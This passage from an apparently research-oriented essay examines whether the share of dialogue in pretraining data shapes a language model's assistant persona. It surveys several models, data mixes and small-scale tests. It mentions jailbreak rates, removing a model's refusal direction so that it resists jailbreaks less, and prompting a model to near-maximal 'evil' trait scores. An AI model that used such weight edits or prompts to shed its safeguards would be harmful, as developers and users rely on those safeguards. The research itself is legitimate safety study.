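The BabyLM Challenge invites researchers to train small models on about as much language as a child hears. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) describes a 135-million-parameter model trained only on conversations between children and their carers, 10 million words in all. Each line was labelled as the child's, the mother's or someone else's.

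Given a carer's remark, the dialogue model ranked the child's real reply above a random one of the same length 64% of the time, compared with 58% for a baseline trained on the full BabyLM corpus. On a standard grammar test, where guessing scores 50%, the dialogue model scored 56% and the baseline 72%.

Recognising a reply that fits is part of keeping speakers apart, but it is much less than having a persona. The model saw only three turns at a time, as the early Twitter chatbot did, so it had little chance to learn that a speaker stays the same person. The comparison is also between a model trained entirely on dialogue and a baseline trained on quite a lot of it, since about 30% of the baseline's corpus was speech addressed to children.

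*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) describes models trained on the BabyLM text plus 50 million words of children's reading, largely news articles. It reports informally, without figures, that these models could not produce conversations of several turns in post-training. A very small model may need a good deal of dialogue before it can converse at all, but this work was preliminary.

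### Why the cases do not line up

| Model | Dialogue share in pretraining | Kind of dialogue | What the test measured | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | About 50%, unit not stated | Public forums | Speaking in an assigned role | No version with less dialogue |
| BlenderBot | All or nearly all | Online discussions | Keeping its own identity | Short memory, fine-tuned on a game |
| Hong and colleagues' model | All | Reddit, with profiles | Following a profile | Rival model had never seen profiles |
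| Talkie | Not published | Whatever its books and newspapers contain | Predicting and writing characters' lines | Old prose, scanning errors, Claude in post-training |
| Padovani and colleagues' model | All | Children and carers | Choosing a fitting reply | Tiny model, three turns at a time |

Sorting these models by dialogue share wouldn't reveal a reliable trend, because each row uses a different test. LaMDA's 85% is based on whether replies suit the mountain it is playing, while BlenderBot's 6.45% is based on whether the model confuses itself with the user. A reply can fail the first test without failing the second.

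The comparisons within a single study are more informative, and none of them suggests that the quantity of dialogue is the main influence. How well BlenderBot stayed in character depended on how often the network referred back to the character description. Hong and colleagues got a large effect by adding profiles to the same sort of conversation. Both results concern whether the model connects a speaker with a description, which a developer could improve without adding more dialogue to the training data.

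### What developers disclose

More models could serve as natural experiments if their developers published clear figures for how much of the training data is dialogue. LaMDA's paper counts dialogue separately but leaves the unit unclear. Levine and colleagues name their data sources but don't give each source's share. Qwen's developers have not published even the mix of languages.

Academic and non-profit teams tend to be more open about their training data. The Allen Institute publishes the composition of Olmo 3's training data. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that about 56% of the first BabyLM corpus is transcribed or scripted speech. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) lists every source for TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text published between 1700 and 1913. Books supplied more than 99% of its 54 billion tokens.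 Parliamentary debates, court proceedings and a small collection of dialogues together supplied about 0.4%.

Even a list of sources this complete does not give the share of dialogue in the training data. A library of books includes plays and novels, and Luo and colleagues did not count the dialogue in them. If a tenth of the book text were dialogue (an invented figure), the true share would be more than twenty times the figure calculated from the list. To get a usable number, a developer would have to run a classifier over passages, not just label the sources.

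TypewriterLM would otherwise be a good candidate for a persona test. Luo and colleagues built its post-training answers almost entirely from words in the old source texts to keep out modern language, so its chat versions should be much less influenced by a modern assistant's manner than Talkie's. They tested its reasoning and knowledge of historical events, and released the base and chat versions.

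## What the evidence implies for choosing pretraining data

Every choice of sources and filters affects the share of dialogue in pretraining data, so developers set that share even if they don't measure it. The best choice depends on which hypothesis about dialogue is true. If extra dialogue makes a model quicker to adopt a new persona, a developer who wants a stable assistant should limit it. The same developer could add plenty of dialogue from consistent speakers if that consistency is what matters. None of the hypotheses has strong support, so developers also need to consider each option's drawbacks and how it could backfire.

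### Limiting dialogue

Limiting dialogue in pretraining data makes sense if dialogue mainly gives a model practice in recognising speakers. There is little evidence that it does, since Google did not compare LaMDA, which readily took on the role of Mount Everest, with a similar model pretrained on less dialogue.

The known performance loss from limiting conversation in pretraining data is small. In DatologyAI's runs, using 3.67% conversation instead of 20% lowered benchmark scores by 0.8 points. Those runs did not go below 3.67%, so they don't show how a stricter cap would affect scores.

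A cap on dialogue might also achieve nothing. Olmo 3 had a usable direction for malice after about 13 billion tokens, and a model can learn about characters from novels. A developer who removes forums from the web crawl and later adds instruction data may change who speaks in the data more than how much dialogue it contains.

If the 4chan results hold for other traits, removing forum text from the pretraining data might make sarcasm, flattery and bullying harder to detect and steer. At worst, the model would be harder for its own developer to control.

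### Choosing speakers and marking their turns

If long exchanges teach a model to keep an identity, developers should favour interviews, plays and threads in which the same people keep returning. The closest evidence is that adding profiles to Reddit threads made a model better at following a profile. That could also make it more likely to adopt a new profile.

Supply and privacy are probably bigger obstacles than computing power. Following one person across many threads means collecting personal details, which developers often try to remove. *Olmo 3* describes a filter that removes academic PDFs linking medical, biographical or employment information to a specific person, with exceptions for documents meant for publication. Plays and published interviews avoid most of the privacy problem, but there are far fewer of them than forum threads.

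Marking speaker changes takes less work, since it only requires a label before each turn. The Allen Institute tried this on instruction data during midtraining. When it used the special markers found in chat models, the model began to write those markers in its own answers. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With labels in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The institute eventually dropped both and separated messages with blank lines.

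Minder and colleagues used a special marker without training the model to predict it, which should avoid this problem. It is less clear that labels would stabilise a persona. Training BlenderBot to name the speaker made its identity mistakes more common. Users can also easily type plain-text labels, which might make a faked transcript more convincing.

### Adding the assistant's voice or relying on post-training

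If models learn personas from any consistent speaker, a developer should add text in the voice of the intended assistant and not worry about the share of dialogue. This option has the best support, because reflections added early in training changed the values of a finished 3-billion-parameter model, while those added late mostly did not.

At the same rate, a corpus of a trillion tokens would need about 5.5 billion tokens of reflections. Minder and colleagues saw a small drop in general ability in the larger models that received reflections in midtraining. They could not tell whether this was due to chance or to the persona taking up capacity otherwise used for facts. The developer also has to settle the assistant's values before pretraining starts, and revising them thoroughly might mean pretraining again. Because the benefit depends partly on the reflections matching the post-training replies,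 a team that later changes its post-training data could waste the work of adding them.

The easiest option is to leave the share of dialogue unchanged and rely on post-training. Minder and colleagues varied the proportion of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%. Adding some safety examples made jailbreaks succeed much less often, but going beyond 5% helped only modestly. The proportion had little effect on results for the constitution questions or the dilemmas, where the choice of pretraining data mattered more.

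The evidence gives developers who mainly worry about jailbreaks little reason to change the share of dialogue in their pretraining data. Post-training alone looks less adequate for shaping the assistant's values, or for protecting a model that other people can download and retrain, than for preventing jailbreaks.

### Finding 163 billion more tokens

Suppose a developer with a corpus of 1 trillion tokens wants to raise dialogue from 3.67% to 20%. Dialogue would grow from 36.7 billion tokens to 200 billion, so the developer would have to find about 163 billion more and remove as many tokens of other text.

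If every other source shrinks by the same proportion, each loses 17%. Protecting some sources means cutting more from the others. The extra dialogue would take up 16.3% of the corpus, while code, mathematics pages, arXiv papers and encyclopaedias together make up 10.4% of Olmo 3's main pretraining mix. Cutting the wrong text can make a model worse. In one trial of Olmo 3's midtraining, the team left out mathematics, code and reasoning data to make room for more web pages, questions and instructions. The model scored 27.5 on mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mix, and was hardly any better at general questions.

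The simplest way to add dialogue is to repeat what the corpus already has, in this case about five and a half times. That is within the Allen Institute's rough limit of four to seven repeats, but repetition can still lower a model's score. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, a model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens scored 45.5%, against 46.2% for one trained on 20 billion different tokens. That loss is almost as large as the gain from more conversation, although here only a fifth of the corpus would be repeated.

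A developer with a larger pool could avoid repeats. Olmo 3's pool has 8.14 trillion tokens of web pages, which would contain about 300 billion tokens of dialogue if 3.67% is typical. The developer would probably have to accept threads that a quality filter would reject. Curated conversation is much scarcer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, lists a Stack Exchange set of 1.26 billion tokens, less than 1% of what the developer needs.

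Rewriting ordinary documents as dialogue could supply the rest, and small models seem good enough for this. Niklaus and colleagues found no benefit from rewriting models larger than about 1 billion parameters, except for one complicated prompt. DatologyAI saw improvements up to 3 billion parameters and little beyond that. By the usual rules of thumb, having a 1-billion-parameter model read and write 163 billion tokens takes under 2% of the computation needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus. Its share of hardware time would be higher, because generating text uses hardware less efficiently than training does.

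The sources also differ in who is speaking.

| Source | Speakers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Natural threads | Many people, most of whom write briefly | Repetition or lower quality |
| Rewritten documents | Whoever the rewriting model invents, often a teacher and a student | The same voices may recur |
| AI chat logs | Many users and one or a few assistants | Public collections are small |

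The two public chatbot logs that Kang and colleagues used, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, contain about a million conversations each. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation, each log would supply about a billion tokens. Only a company with a popular chatbot could collect 163 billion tokens from chat logs.

Threads of natural dialogue might weaken a persona by making the model quicker to switch between speakers, while tens of billions of tokens from one assistant might strengthen that assistant's persona.

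Rewriting can also remove speakers. For Olmo 3's midtraining, the Allen Institute had GPT-4o mini turn posts and comments from academic parts of Reddit into multiple-choice questions, so little of the original conversation can have survived. These questions supplied 5.9% of the midtraining tokens, and a developer who counted them as Reddit dialogue would overestimate how much turn-taking the model had seen.

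### Conversation data in current open models

The Allen Institute keeps question-and-answer and chat data out of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage for practical reasons. There is usually too little of it to matter among 6 trillion tokens, and it affects benchmarks so strongly that it would make tests of other data hard to interpret. In midtraining, adding instruction and reasoning data raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7.

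Chat still influences the main stage indirectly. The classifier that rates web pages for quality learned from examples that included WildChat and the synthetic conversations in UltraChat, so it may favour pages that resemble chat. The institute sorted web pages by topic and quality but not by format, so it did not directly set the share of dialogue.

Other developers add instruction data earlier. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a 30-billion-parameter model. Data in instruction format made up 3.5% of the 20 trillion tokens in its first phase and 8.5% of the next phase, when the learning rate fell. These percentages apparently leave out some instruction data that the team classified as reasoning, which would raise them to roughly 7% and 15%. In the pool for a final phase on long documents, the share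 was about 73%.

The training data for Soofi S also included synthetic dialogues in which a teacher explains code to a student step by step. The team counted these as code, so even an unusually detailed list of sources can understate the share of dialogue.

Nvidia has mixed synthetic instruction data into pretraining for several models. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) both list this data, along with a web category that includes Reddit, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also describes adding reasoning examples. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding instruction data in the later stages of pretraining. The first stage sorted web pages into 26 topics, including online communities. Later stages used 14 academic and professional fields and stricter quality thresholds, so ordinary forum talk probably became rarer as instruction text became more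 common.

Much of this instruction text comes from other companies' models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, an Nvidia dataset whose synthetic examples come mostly from Qwen and DeepSeek models. Soofi S used the same dataset. A developer who adds it may be teaching the model to sound like a rival assistant long before post-training. Anyone who distributes the resulting model must also meet requirements in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

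These developers cite instruction following, reasoning and benchmark scores as the reasons for their choices. Their data mixes show that adding such text is practical at large scale, but they are not evidence that it makes a persona more stable.

### Who benefits from a clearer trait

A clear direction for malice makes the trait easier for a developer to suppress, but also easier for anyone with a copy of the model to bring back. Minder and colleagues say this "alignment paradox" may explain why their models with reflections lost the most resistance to jailbreaks when the team removed the direction associated with refusals.

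How much this matters depends on who can access the model's internals. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, outsiders normally cannot edit the activations, so a clearer representation mostly helps the company and could make the model safer. If the company publishes the model, outsiders can use the representation too, so the same data mix could make the model more vulnerable.

Keeping a trait vague is a weak defence when a prompt can bring it out. *DIAL* (2026) tested seven traits on Gemma 2 9B, scoring each from 0 to 100. Prompting alone raised the average score from 12.1 to 92.6, and the score for "evil" from 0 to 99.5. Adding a technique that strengthens the model's response to the prompt raised the average by only about 2 more points and lowered coherence from 84.2 to 73.3 or lower.

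Acting evil in a test is different from helping with a crime, and other models may resist prompts better. Still, a developer who removes text about a trait may lose a way to detect it and gain very little protection. For dialogue, the conflict arises only if more conversation sharpens the model's representation of traits, which the 4chan runs could not show.

### Acting now or waiting

The main argument for acting now is that pretraining is hard to redo. It took over 90% of the computing power used to develop Olmo 3, whereas a round of supervised fine-tuning, including tests of four learning rates, took about two days. If early text shapes values in a way that later text can't, a developer who waits for conclusive evidence may be stuck with the wrong data mix for a generation of models.

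The argument for waiting to change the dialogue share is that nobody knows whether more dialogue makes a persona easier or harder to manipulate. Capping the share and increasing it are both defensible, and either could make the persona worse. Lower benchmark scores are better established than any benefit to the persona, and developers can revise post-training whenever they learn more.

The evidence seems strong enough to justify steps that take little effort, such as recording each document's format and checking whose voice the synthetic data is written in. Adding text in the assistant's own voice is a reasonable experiment for a team that also controls post-training. Adding or removing 163 billion tokens solely for the sake of the persona is much harder to justify.

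### Checks on small models

Before fixing a mix, a developer should measure the dialogue in it passage by passage, and count how many turns each speaker takes.

The Allen Institute's "microanneals" test a data source with little compute. The team continues training an existing model on 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion from the web, then compares it with the same model trained on 10 billion more tokens of web text. To test how dialogue affects personas, a developer could use natural threads as the source in one run and the same threads rewritten as articles in another. Briefly post-training both models on identical data would show whether any difference persists in the assistant. But this method only tests dialogue that comes late in training.

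Testing the effect of early dialogue requires training models from scratch. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes models with 0.6 to 2.5 billion parameters, trained on 12 to 50 billion tokens from a mix that was 11.9% Reddit. Many teams could afford to vary the Reddit share at this scale.

Developers can screen mixes with much smaller models first. For Olmo 3, the institute used a method that *Olmix* (Chen, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. The method trains many 30-million-parameter models on different mixes, for 3 billion tokens each, and uses their scores to predict how any other mix would do. A developer could also predict a persona score this way. Models this small can't play a character coherently, so the score would have to be based on probabilities, such as how much a description of a rude speaker raises the probability of a rude reply.

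With larger models, researchers can judge the text itself. Moskvoretskii and colleagues have prompts suited to base models, in which a few examples establish the character before a short conversation or story begins. For stories, two to five examples worked better than one. Some prompts should be mild, because researchers can't distinguish two models that both score 99.5 for evil. The prompts should also push traits in both directions. *DIAL* reports coherence alongside the trait scores and takes the median rating from three judge models, which are both useful safeguards.

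Drift needs a separate test, but the test does not require thousands of long conversations. A developer could reuse a limited set of dialogues for every test question, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did, and compare how each small chat model's answers change as the conversation gets longer.

The developer also needs to know how noisy these scores are. The Allen Institute looked for unreliable benchmarks by measuring how much scores varied over the last 50 checkpoints of a finished training run. If a persona score varies as much between neighbouring checkpoints as it does between two data mixes, the developer can't use it to choose between them. Training each mix from several random starts would give a better estimate of the noise. The developer should then give the models trained on the most promising mixes two kinds of post-training, one that matches the voice in the pretraining data and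 one that does not, to see whether their advantage depends on the match.
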